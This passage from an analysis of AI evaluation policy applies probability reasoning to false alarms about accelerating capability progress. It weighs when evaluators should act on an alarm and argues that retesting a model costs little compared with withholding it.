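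The same rule applies to alarms about the pace of progress. Suppose there is a 10% chance that progress has accelerated, and a monitor detects 90% of real accelerations but has Ho and colleagues' average false-alarm rate of 38%. The probability of an acceleration rises to 21% after an alarm and falls to 2% without one. If missing an acceleration is 20 times as bad as acting on a false alarm, it makes sense to act after an alarm and wait otherwise. If a miss is only three times as bad, even an alarm isn't enough to justify acting.

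Frequent monitoring makes false alarms more common. Four independent checks, each with a 38% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm 85% of the time. The real figure would be lower because successive checks on the same index share most of their data, but an evaluator who stopped a company's work after every alarm would still often stop it needlessly.

A rule can set a lower threshold for further testing than for withholding a model, because testing is much less disruptive. An evaluator who sees a suspicious result can rerun the newest models with more tokens, a different scaffold and harder tasks. If a careful retest takes one to two weeks, METR's figure, the best time horizon grows by only 5% to 9% in that time. Waiting for a better measurement therefore does little harm, as long as the company doesn't release the model or use it more widely in the meantime.
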